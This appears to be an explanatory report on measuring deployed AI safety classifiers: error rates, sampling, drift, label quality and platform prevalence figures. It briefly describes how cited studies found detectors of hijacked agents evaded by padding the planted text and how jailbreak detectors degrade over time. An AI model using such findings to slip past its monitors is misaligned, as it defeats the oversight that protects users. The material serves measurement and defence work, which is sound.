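# Measuring AI safety classifiers and their training labels after deployment

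## What is measured after launch, and why it is difficult

A safeguard classifier is an automated system that labels an AI model's inputs, outputs, or actions as allowed or harmful. The developer can then block the harmful items, send them to a less capable model, or pass them to a human reviewer. Large language models usually learn in training to refuse dangerous requests, but people find prompts that get around the refusal (jailbreaks), so companies that run these models add separate classifiers as a second chance to stop the exchange.

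Before release, a developer can test a classifier on examples that someone has already labelled. After release, the traffic arrives without labels and in enormous volume. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) that its classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, while interfering as little as possible with harmless content. The methods for measuring whether they do this are new. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three expert workshops and 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They found wide agreement that AI systems need monitoring after release, but few validated methods for doing it and no settled vocabulary.

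### From a score to a decision

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes several common ways to build these classifiers. A developer can prompt a language model to judge whether a text is harmful, or train a model further for that one task, sometimes on examples generated from written rules. Another option, which uses less computation, is a linear probe, a very small classifier that takes the main model's internal activations as input. Probes add almost no delay, but they generally need retraining for each new version of the main model.

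A classifier usually outputs a score, say between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system flags an item. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026), a test of models that vet the actions of programming agents, uses a threshold of 0.5. Another approach is to choose the threshold that catches a target share of attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied agents that an attacker has redirected through instructions planted in, for example, an email. They set each detector's threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data, but on new data one detector flagged only 68% of attacks.

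Lowering a classifier's threshold flags more harmful items but also more harmless ones. Where to set it depends on what happens after a flag, which varies a lot. Anthropic lists several actions, including adding instructions to the model's prompt when a user seems to be producing spam or malware, stopping the response entirely in a narrow set of cases, and warning users or terminating their accounts. Mistakenly terminating an account harms the user far more than mistakenly adding an instruction.

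### One million conversations

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier flags 95% of the harmful ones and 0.05% of the harmless ones. Each conversation then belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether it is harmful and whether it was flagged.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives, or misses) | 100 |
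| Harmless | about 500 (false positives, or false alarms) | about 999,400 (true negatives) | 999,900 |
| Total | about 595 | about 999,405 | 1,000,000 |

Five rates come out of this table, and much confusion in public discussion comes from swapping one for another.

- Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is harmful: 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%.
- Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags: 95 of 100, or 95%.
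- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: about 500 of 999,900, or 0.05%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 95 of about 595, or 16%.
- The refusal rate is the share of all traffic that the system blocks, rightly or wrongly. If every flag leads to a block, it is 595 in 1,000,000, or about 0.06%.

The refusal rate and the false positive rate are nearly equal here, which is why people confuse them. They diverge when the traffic changes. If an organised group raises the number of harmful conversations from 100 to 1,000, the refusal rate more than doubles, to about 0.145%, while the false positive rate stays the same.

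Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless for this job. The classifier above is right about 99.95% of the time, but a program that never flags anything would score higher, at 99.99%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) makes the same point about rare events in general, and adds that many false alarms can lead staff to ignore the true ones.

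A precision of 16% surprises people who have just read "95% recall" and "0.05% false positives". The cause is the base rate. With prevalence π, recall R and false positive rate F,

precision = (π × R) / (π × R + (1 − π) × F)

The same formula appears in work on phishing websites, in *PhreshPhish* (2025), and in the study of hijacked agents by Abbasi and colleagues. Recall and the false positive rate describe how a fixed classifier treats each class of item, so a change in prevalence alone leaves them untouched. Precision moves with it. Here is the same classifier on different traffic:

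| Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% (a typical balanced test set) | 99.9% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 66% |
| 0.01% (the example) | 16% |
| 0.001% | 2% |

To reach even 50% precision at a prevalence of 0.01%, this classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.0095%, or roughly one false alarm in 10,500 harmless conversations.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts. The company compared the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Published tests mostly have a much higher prevalence. In the eleven evaluations of agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up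 between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

They then calculated how precise one of their own detectors would be when attacks are rare. It had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless session about 88% of the time. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Precision rose to 0.117 when the harmless sessions were all ordinary, and fell to 0.039 when they were all difficult ones that resemble attacks. A precision figure therefore needs to be reported with the prevalence of attacks and the make-up of the harmless traffic.

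The prevalence of attacks is usually a guess, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of prevalences. In its hypothetical deployment of 100,000 interactions, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks. If attacks are ten times rarer, the defence has to cut its false alarms tenfold to keep the same precision. The paper also notes that the acceptable precision depends on the consequences of a false alarm, and that more false alarms may be justified for a callback before a large money transfer than for a block on routine calls.

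The unit of counting can change a rate too. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of the users active in a given week. When several classifiers run side by side, the false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per classifier or per action. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* scores each action against 23 rules and counts a harmless action as interrupted if any score reaches 0.5. If every rule had a false positive rate of 0.05% and the errors were independent, about 1.1% of harmless actions would be interrupted.

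### Why misses are harder to count than false alarms

False alarms are easier to find than misses because they are all among the flagged conversations. In the example, a team that reads all 595 flagged conversations will find the 500 or so false alarms within days. The five misses are among the 999,405 unflagged conversations, which nobody had any reason to read.

Labelling a random sample of conversations would reveal what the classifier misses, but the sample would have to be very large because harmful conversations are rare. A random sample of 10,000 contains one harmful conversation on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. The chance that it contains a harmful conversation the classifier missed is only about 5%. Reviewers would have to label 200,000 conversations to expect a single miss. To estimate recall to within about five percentage points, they would need some 73 harmful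 conversations, which means labelling around 730,000 at random. No developer will pay for that, so much of the work in this field goes into avoiding it, for instance by sampling suspicious items more heavily and then weighting the results to correct for the bias.

### How much a sample can prove

Any rate that comes from a sample has a margin of error. For a share p that reviewers observe in n randomly chosen items, the textbook 95% interval is

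p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If reviewers read 200 randomly chosen flagged conversations and judge 32 of them harmful, the estimated precision is 16%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.9% to 21.1%. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many labels.

The formula breaks down when n is small or p is close to 0 or 1, which is where safeguard figures tend to live. If a classifier flags 19 of 20 harmful test items, the formula gives a recall between 85.4% and 104.6%. The Wilson interval avoids such impossible values by pulling the estimate towards the middle and allowing unequal margins. With z = 1.96 it is

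(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

and for 19 of 20 it runs from 76.4% to 99.1%. That is a wide range for a result that most readers would report as "95% recall". With 95 of 100 the range narrows to between 88.8% and 97.8%.

*SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), uses Wilson intervals for this reason. It also computes precision at assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%, using the lower limit for recall and the upper limit for the false positive rate. If it used the observed rates instead, any test set that produced no false positives would imply 100% precision at every prevalence.

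If an event does not occur in n independent trials, the upper 95% limit for its rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no event in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Medical researchers have discussed the rule since at least 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and they use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had.

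Reviewers who find no harmful conversations in a random sample of 10,000 can conclude that prevalence is probably below 0.03%. That still allows 300 harmful conversations in a million, three times the number in the example. A developer who runs 500 harmless prompts through a classifier without a single flag has shown a false positive rate below 0.6%, which is compatible with 6,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. The developer would need to run 6,000 harmless prompts without a flag to support a claim that the rate is below 0.05%.

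One text-based detector in the tests by Abbasi and colleagues flagged none of 825 harmless sessions. By the rule of three, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.36%. With that false positive rate, precision would be respectable at the 2% attack rate the study considered, but could be as low as 2% if only one session in 10,000 were an attack.

The rule also applies to subgroups, where smaller samples can rule out less. If only 300 of the 10,000 sampled conversations are in Ukrainian and none is found to be harmful, the prevalence in that language could still be as high as 1%. The rule also assumes that the reviewers would have recognised a harmful event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the search was whenever a report says "no events", as well as how many patients it covered.

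### Selective review and blocked exchanges

In practice, reviewers mostly read conversations the classifier has flagged, as the Frontier Model Forum describes. They find far more harmful conversations this way for the same amount of reading. In the example, about one in six flagged conversations is harmful, compared with one in 200,000 of the rest. But reviewers can measure only the classifier's precision from labels on flagged conversations.

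If recall drops from 95% to 50%, the pile will hold 50 harmful conversations and 500 false alarms, and reviewers will see precision fall from 16% to 9%. An unchanged classifier would produce almost the same pile in a month with half as many harmful conversations, so reviewers can't tell the two cases apart from the pile alone. If the developer then retrains only on the reviewed items, the new training data will include hundreds of corrected false alarms but no corrected misses.

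Complaints are biased in the same direction, because a biologist whose question the system wrongly blocked has a reason to write in, while someone who got what they wanted past the filter does not. A participant in the NIST workshops, whom Rao and colleagues quote, expected pop-up surveys to draw answers only from unhappy people. Stored logs help because a slower, stronger classifier can later search them for what the live one missed, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that keeping them raises privacy concerns for users.

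When a classifier blocks a request before the model answers, nobody learns what the model would have written. The model might have refused on its own, or given a wrong or harmless answer, and in those cases the block prevented no harm. This makes harmful cases difficult to count, because researchers often define harm by the outcome. In the recorded agent sessions that Abbasi and colleagues took from the benchmark AgentDojo, a session counts as compromised only if the attacker's goal was reached. There were 2,294 compromised sessions and another 4,987 in which an attack failed. Adding the failed attacks to the harmless group raised one detector's AUROC from 0.473, no better than chance, to 0.626, with no change to the detector. When a live system blocks an attack early, developers cannot tell which of these two groups it belongs in. One way to avoid this problem is shadow deployment, in which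 the developer runs a new classifier on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. However, anything the existing safeguards miss then goes through, even if the new classifier flags it.

### Drift

A classifier's error rates can also change after they are measured, because traffic, the model or attackers' behaviour changes. Such a change is called drift. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly drift can happen, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained only on data from the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

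To remedy this, the researchers had the detector label the new traffic each week, then retrained it on those labels as if they were correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with no human labels after the first month. It worked because general-purpose jailbreaks changed slowly, so each new version was similar enough to the last for the current detector to recognise it. The researchers say the method fails on a wholly new kind of attack, because the detector would label it harmless and then be retrained on that error. Their timeline is also partly reconstructed, since for many of the jailbreaks they drew each day's samples according to votes on a website where people shared them. They also assume that attackers either do not know about the detector or do not try to beat it.

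Attackers may need little effort to evade a detector. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the planted text in each attack, recall fell from 77% to 3% for one detector and from 68% to zero for another. Both detectors had learned to use the length of a tool's output as a clue, and the attacker controls that length. The researchers checked only the detectors' scores, not whether the padded attacks would still have fooled the agent.

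Harmless traffic also drifts, which causes false alarms. When the same researchers hid the names of the tools an agent was calling, to imitate a workplace full of unfamiliar software, one detector's false positive rate rose from 19% to 66% at the same threshold. Noticing such a shift from live data requires fresh labels. Rao and colleagues report from the research literature that these labels are often late, expensive or unavailable.

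### When the reviewer is wrong

The discussion so far has treated human labels as the truth, but in hard cases a label is one opinion. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists judge whether ChatGPT's replies in serious mental-health conversations were desirable, the experts agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

When a harm is rare, reviewers' false positives can outnumber the real cases even if reviewers seldom make mistakes. Suppose reviewers label 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, one of which is harmful. If they label that one correctly but wrongly call 0.1% of the others harmful, they will report about 11 harmful conversations, overstating prevalence elevenfold. A classifier that flagged only the real case would appear to have a recall of 9% instead of 100%. Statisticians can correct for this if they know how often reviewers make mistakes, which takes another round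 of labelling.

Unclear cases raise a related problem. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* leaves the 1.5% of labels that are unknown or excluded out of its main error rates. This is reasonable on a test set, but in the million conversations above, 1.5% would be 15,000 items, 150 times the number of harmful ones.

### Three separate questions

A published error rate invites the reader to ask whether the safeguard works, but that lumps together three questions with different evidence behind them.

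Evaluators check whether the classifier is right by comparing its decisions with labels they trust, on traffic similar to the real traffic. They report recall and the false positive rate, each with an uncertainty interval.

To check whether the labels are right, careful reviewers re-examine them under the written policy and count how many they would reverse. A classifier can agree perfectly with its labels and still block legitimate questions. If the training labels treat every question about viruses as harmful, a test that uses the same labels will show no false positives even though the classifier blocks virologists. Moving the threshold is a poor fix for this problem, which requires rewriting the rules or relabeling the data.

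Developers can easily collect measurements after launch without acting on them. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe said it was unclear what the plan is once monitoring turns up an anomaly. To show that its measurements led to a change in the system, a developer needs to name the change, such as a new threshold, corrected labels, a retrained classifier or a narrower policy, and give the same rate before and after it. This comparison is difficult when the method of measurement also changes. OpenAI cautions that its definitions and tools keep evolving, so its future measurements may not be directly comparable to its past ones.

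## Random samples and prevalence reports on social platforms

Social media companies have the longest public record of measuring what gets past their filters. YouTube's published series starts in the last quarter of 2017. The companies sample from everything that people saw, rather than reading only flagged items.

### Counting views

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes the prevalence of several kinds of forbidden content, meaning the estimated share of all views that went to each kind. Staff draw a sample of views and label the post in each as violating or not. Sometimes two people label the same post, and a third decides if they disagree. Meta counts views rather than posts because some posts reach far more people than others.

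Prevalence in this sense covers only the harm that Meta failed to prevent, so a post that a filter removes before anyone sees it adds nothing to the figure. Prevalence therefore can't be converted into recall. It falls when the filter improves, but also when people post harmful material less often.

YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, the share of views that went to videos breaking its rules, excluding spam. Google's *Transparency Report* shows that it fell from 0.63–0.72% in late 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in the last quarter of 2024. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts nudity and sexual activity at 0.07–0.08% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21%.

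These ranges are 95% confidence intervals. With simple random sampling, a range of 0.07% to 0.08% would require about 1.15 million labelled views, or about 290,000 if the range were twice as wide before rounding. For the rarest violations, Meta gives only an upper limit. By the rule of three, a limit of 0.04% requires about 7,500 randomly sampled views with no violations.

### Mistaken removals

Since late 2025 Meta has also published its enforcement precision. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines this as the share of the content it acted against that broke the rules. Reviewers estimate that share by relabelling a sample of the content. The first worldwide figures, in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), were more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. By the end of June 2026 they had reached about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram.

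Meta presented the 2025 result in two ways. About one removal in ten was a mistake, and less than 0.1% of everything posted was removed by mistake. The second number looks far better only because its denominator includes the hundreds of billions of items that Meta did not remove.

A company can raise its precision by removing only the clearest cases, but it then misses more violations. The trade magazine Social Media Today argued in December 2025 that Meta was doing this and letting through content its systems could have caught. Meta's own reports support this argument in at least one case, where the trade-off is visible because Meta published both enforcement mistakes and prevalence. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) announced a cut of more than 75% in weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States, and also said that changes made to reduce mistakes had increased the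 prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook.

Quarterly averages can also hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug in late 2025 that more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period. If mistaken removals double for one week out of thirteen, the quarterly total rises by only 8%.

### Weighted sampling

To get more information from each label, Meta samples some parts of its platform more heavily than others. For example, if people see more violations in Groups than in the main Feed, Meta samples more views from Groups. The results then need reweighting to correct for the uneven sampling. The same method can estimate a classifier's recall.

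Suppose a classifier gives a high score to 1,000 of 1,000,000 items and a low score to the other 999,000. Reviewers label 500 of the high-scoring items and find 50 harmful. They labelled half the group, so each harmful item they found represents two, which implies 100 harmful items in the group. They also label 5,000 of the low-scoring items and find one harmful. Each labelled item in this group represents about 200 items (999,000/5,000), so the one harmful item implies that the classifier missed about 200.

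In general, if item i had a probability πᵢ of entering the sample, it counts 1/πᵢ times:

estimated harmful items = sum of 1/πᵢ over the harmful items found = 50 × 2 + 1 × 200 = 300

The estimated prevalence is 0.03% and the estimated recall is 100/300, or 33%. Ignoring the weights and dividing 51 finds by 5,500 labels would give a prevalence of 0.93%, about 31 times too high.

A uniform random sample of 5,500 items from the million would have contained one or two harmful items instead of 51. But 50 of the 51 come from the high-scoring items, and the recall estimate depends almost entirely on the one found among the lower-scoring items.

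| Harmful items found among 5,000 low scorers | Implied misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 200 | 33% |
| 2 | 400 | 20% |
| 3 | 600 | 14% |

If a reviewer changes their mind about that one item, the recall estimate jumps from 33% to 100%. The Wilson interval for one find in 5,000 low scorers corresponds to about 35 to 1,130 misses, which puts recall between 8% and 74%, even treating the count of 100 harmful high scorers as exact. With ten finds in 50,000 low scorers, the range would still be 21% to 48%.

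### Pinterest's daily estimate

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run every day for over a year. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views that day multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's enforcement models, rather than set by which of two groups it falls into. A large language model then labels the selected items under the written policy, and the estimate weights each item by the inverse of its selection probability.

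The risk score only affects which items get labeled, so a bad score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. In a simulation with a badly degraded score, the 95% interval became 63% wider, but the average estimate moved by less than 0.3%. In live use, choosing items by risk score as well as view counts multiplied the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11, depending on the policy. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each of the three policies in the paper.

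Relying too heavily on the score backfires. When the simulation raised the score to the fourth power, a fifth of the sampled items were violating, yet the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score. A handful of low-scoring items had entered the sample with enormous weights, much like the one find in the example above. A common diagnostic is the effective sample size,

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

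which in that simulation was only about 100 for 10,000 labels. It doesn't catch every problem, though. The 5,500 labels in the example have an effective sample size of about 5,010, and recall still depends on one item. Pinterest therefore also tracks how many violating items each sample contains.

Collecting more labels doesn't help against labelling errors, which inflate the measured prevalence of a rare harm. With the labeller's recall r and false positive rate f, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true figure:

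true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

If a labeller with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% reports a prevalence of 0.19%, the true prevalence is (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or about 0.1%. But if the false positive rate is actually 0.15%, the true prevalence is only about 0.045%. Estimating a false positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points takes roughly 15,000 items that careful reviewers have confirmed as harmless. Dobi and colleagues publish the uncorrected figure until the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence, and then apply the correction.

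Pinterest checks the language model's labels by sending a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. It also tests the model on a set of items labelled by experts, which *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes in more detail.

### Checking the figure every week

A team that checks each new figure in a daily or weekly series against an ordinary confidence interval will probably raise false alarms. Suppose the true rate stays constant, and the team raises an alarm whenever the week's 95% interval excludes last year's value. Each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one over 52 independent weeks is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. A dashboard that tracks 20 countries separately would average about one false alarm a week.

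Pinterest uses a stricter rule. It alerts staff when the weekly average moves by more than the smallest change its samples can reliably detect, which is 5% to 6.5% of the average level for the three policies. Under the paper's simplest assumptions, this threshold is 2.8 standard errors. Noise alone would trigger an alert in about 0.5% of comparisons, so a year of weekly checks would have roughly a one in four chance of producing a false alarm. A real change of exactly the threshold size would trigger an alert only half the time.

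A confidence sequence controls the false alarms properly. The documentation of glide, a Python library for this kind of estimate, defines it as a series of intervals that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, all contain the true value. The simplest way to build one is to divide the 5% error allowance among the weeks. If week t gets 5%/(t(t + 1)), the first three weeks get 2.5%, 0.83%, and 0.42%, and the total never exceeds 5% however long the checking goes on. By week 52, the interval would be more than twice as wide as an ordinary one from the same week's data. In practice, researchers use methods that lose less precision because they pool evidence from all the weeks so far.

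Podkopaev and Ramdas turned this into a monitor for deployed models in 2022. Before release, the developer computes an upper bound U₀ on the model's error rate. After release, people label a fresh sample in each period, and the developer computes a lower bound Lₜ on the average error rate since launch. The monitor raises an alarm when

Lₜ > U₀ + ε

where ε is the deterioration the developer is willing to tolerate. Because Lₜ comes from a confidence sequence, the developer can check it as often as they like. Statisticians call this property anytime-valid.

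An anytime-valid monitor gives fewer false alarms than ordinary weekly intervals but detects real changes later, as a simulation in glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* shows. In the simulation, an AI assistant invents facts in 28% of conversations, and the alarm threshold is 30%. With no change in the true rate, the ordinary intervals gave four false alarms in 50 weeks and the anytime-valid monitor gave none. In a second run, the rate began to climb after week 15. The ordinary intervals gave their first alarm in week 10, before the rate had changed, and the monitor gave its first in week 38. By then the true weekly rate had been above the threshold for 20 weeks and stood at about 55%.

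Much of this delay comes from averaging over the whole period since launch, because the good early weeks dilute the bad later ones. The simulation also allowed a 30% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have delayed the alarm further. For a safeguard against rare but severe harm, 20 weeks is far too long. A developer could restart the average at fixed intervals, but would then have to divide the allowed chance of a false alarm among the restarts.

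### Adding a model's labels to a few human ones

Human labels limit how fast any of these monitors can react. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add cheap labels from a model and use a small human-labelled sample to correct them. In its basic form the estimate is

model's rate on the large sample + (human rate − model's rate) on the small sample

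Suppose a developer wants to estimate the precision of this week's flags. A model labels 10,000 flagged conversations and marks 45% as harmful. People label another 500 and mark 50% as harmful, while the model marks 46% of the same 500. The corrected estimate is 45% + (50% − 46%), or 49%. If the human and model labels differ on 6% of conversations, the margin of error is about ±2.3 percentage points, compared with ±4.4 from the 500 human labels alone. People would have to label more than three times as many conversations to get the same margin without the model.

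The model's labels are safe to use only with the correction. In an experiment in *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025), which builds anytime-valid tests from a different measure of evidence, estimates from predicted labels alone clustered tightly around the wrong value. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proposes a monitor that needs no human labels after release, but Zhang and colleagues object that such methods depend on assumptions about the model that are hard to verify. The limit on false alarms in their own method holds however bad the labelling model is, and a bad model only makes the monitor slower.

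The method helps less with harmful conversations that the live classifier misses. If the labelling model misses them too, only the human sample can reveal them, and a sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations would again contain only one or two. The guarantee also assumes that the human labels are correct and that people label a random sample from each period, so it doesn't hold if a developer sends them only user complaints.

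### When the labels or the rules change

None of these methods can distinguish a change in what people saw from a change in how reviewers labeled it. Meta's series contain several changes in labeling. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed a rise in violent content on Facebook to better training of the reviewers who label the samples, and later reports gave similar explanations.

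| Quarter | Series | Reported change | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | Nudity, Instagram | Rise | Better measurement, no real increase |
| Q3 2025 | Nudity and violent content, both platforms | Rise | Largely reviewer training and workflow |
| Q4 2025 | Nudity, Instagram | 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% | Reviewer training and workflow |
| Q4 2025 | Violent content, Facebook | 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
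| Q2 2026 (from Q4 2025) | Nudity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% | Language models closed enforcement gaps |
| Q2 2026 (from Q4 2025) | Violent content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15% | Real-world events |

The two ranges for nudity on Instagram in late 2025 don't overlap, so a statistically perfect monitor would have raised an alarm, although by Meta's account most or all of the change came from the reviewers. The fall in nudity on Facebook in 2026 may have a similar problem. Meta had announced in March that AI tools would help measure prevalence from its next reports onwards, so its measurement method may have changed in the same period as its enforcement.

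Replacing one labelling model with another can also have a large effect. On one Pinterest policy, Dobi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points above.

Policy changes can also make prevalence figures hard to compare over time. YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* attributes a slight rise in the violative view rate to the change. Videos that had been allowed now counted as violations. The NZ Herald pointed out in 2021 that the rate depends on YouTube's own rulings, so it could also fall if the company judged fewer videos to be violations. The figures had not been independently audited at the time.

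A platform can label the same sample under both the old and the new rules to see how much of a jump in the rate comes from the rules alone. Pinterest does something close to this by recording which version of the policy and prompt produced each label, and by relabelling old samples from time to time. If a platform publishes only the new figure, outsiders can't separate the effect of the rules from a real change. YouTube's rate fell from about 0.20% to 0.10% between the second and third quarters of 2021, but Google says it keeps improving its method, so the published figures alone can't show whether viewers were better off.

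### From public posts to private conversations

Counting views suits a platform where one post can reach millions of people. Meta acknowledges that the metric assumes harm grows in proportion to views. This is a rough assumption even on a social platform, because eight violating views in 10,000 could mean eight people who each saw one bad post or one teenager who saw eight. YouTube's rate also weights all violations equally, so a view of a gambling video counts as much as a view of a video that incites violence. Dobi and colleagues suggest also measuring the share of users who saw at least one violating item, but leave this for future work.

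The assumption fails altogether when a chatbot helps someone make a weapon. That conversation normally has one reader, and the harm depends on what that person does next. A developer would do better to count conversations and users, and to report the most dangerous categories separately.

Rare violations are also harder to sample. At a prevalence of 0.001%, a purely random sample of 100,000 items, Pinterest's largest daily labeling budget, would contain only about one violation. Weighted sampling helps only as far as the risk score ranks harmful conversations above harmless ones, and a jailbreak that gets past the live classifier may well get a low risk score too.

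Random sampling also raises privacy concerns. Meta's prevalence figures leave out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct, so they offer no precedent for sampling private chats. A random sample of chatbot traffic consists almost entirely of conversations by people who have done nothing suspicious. A language model could do most of the labelling, but people would still have to check its false positive rate. At the error rates in the Pinterest example, they would have to read about 15,000 harmless private conversations.

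Outsiders also can't check a chatbot company's figures the way they can check a social platform's. Anyone can watch a public YouTube video and dispute the ruling on it, but usually only the user who asked for a harmful chatbot response sees it.

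## OpenAI's moderation endpoint: choosing live traffic to label

OpenAI gave the first detailed public account of how an AI developer selects and labels its customers' private traffic. Its moderation endpoint is a free service that checks text for sexual, hateful or violent content and for the promotion of self-harm (OpenAI, *New and improved content moderation tooling*). *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI trained the classifier behind the endpoint.

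Public datasets were a poor substitute for live traffic because they consisted largely of short texts from sites such as Twitter and Wikipedia, while OpenAI's customers sent much longer ones. But harmful examples were rare in live traffic. Only 0.017% of sampled user prompts contained hateful threats, so labellers would have had to read nearly 600,000 random prompts to find a hundred that did.

### From traffic to training set

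In each round, OpenAI drew a large random sample of production data from customers who had consented to this use, masked personal information, and scored the texts with its current classifier. It then picked some texts for labelling at random from the whole sample, some at random from those scoring above a threshold in some category, and some because their scores were close to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain. Choosing examples for their value to training is called active learning. The picks from the whole sample kept part of the training data representative of live traffic.

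To make the sample more even, OpenAI also grouped the texts by metadata and weighted each group in proportion to the square root of its size. A group with 10,000 candidates would get ten times as many places as a group with 100, rather than a hundred times. After people labelled the selected texts, OpenAI retrained and tested the classifier, then used the new version to score the next draw.

The researchers tested whether this beat random selection by training one classifier with each method, both starting from the same 6,000 public examples. In each of three rounds, the current classifier scored 500,000 production texts, and the researchers added about 2,000 of them to the training set after labelling. The table gives the share of selected texts that received each label. A text can have more than one label.

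| Category | Random selection | Active selection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |
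| None of these | 96.57% | 59.54% | – |

Overall, about 40% of the actively selected texts were harmful, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The ratio between the two was highest for hateful threats, but it is also least certain there. If the percentages cover all 6,000 or so texts from the three rounds, random selection found about two hateful threats and active selection about 40. With so few in the random group, the true ratio could easily be half or double the reported one.

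Active selection also produced the better classifier in every category. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier gets 1, and one that assigns scores at random gets roughly the prevalence of the harm.

In a separate experiment, adding labelled production data improved a classifier more than adding synthetic data did. A classifier trained on 90,000 public examples had an AUPRC of 0.063 for self-harm on production traffic. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised it to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled production samples raised it to 0.621. For hate, the corresponding figures were 0.417, 0.551 and 0.843.

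### Why the training sample cannot serve as a test

A sample chosen this way gives wrong error rates unless the developer weights it. Suppose a draw of 500,000 texts contains 17,000 harmful ones. The classifier flags 10,000 of these, along with 5,000 harmless texts. For training, the developer labels 1,000 random flagged texts and 1,000 random texts from the whole draw, and someone then uses the 2,000 labels to evaluate the same classifier. On average, they would see:

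| | True value | Unweighted training sample |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 3.4% | 35% |
| Recall | 59% | 98% |
| False positive rate | 1.0% | 26% |
| Precision | 67% | 67% |

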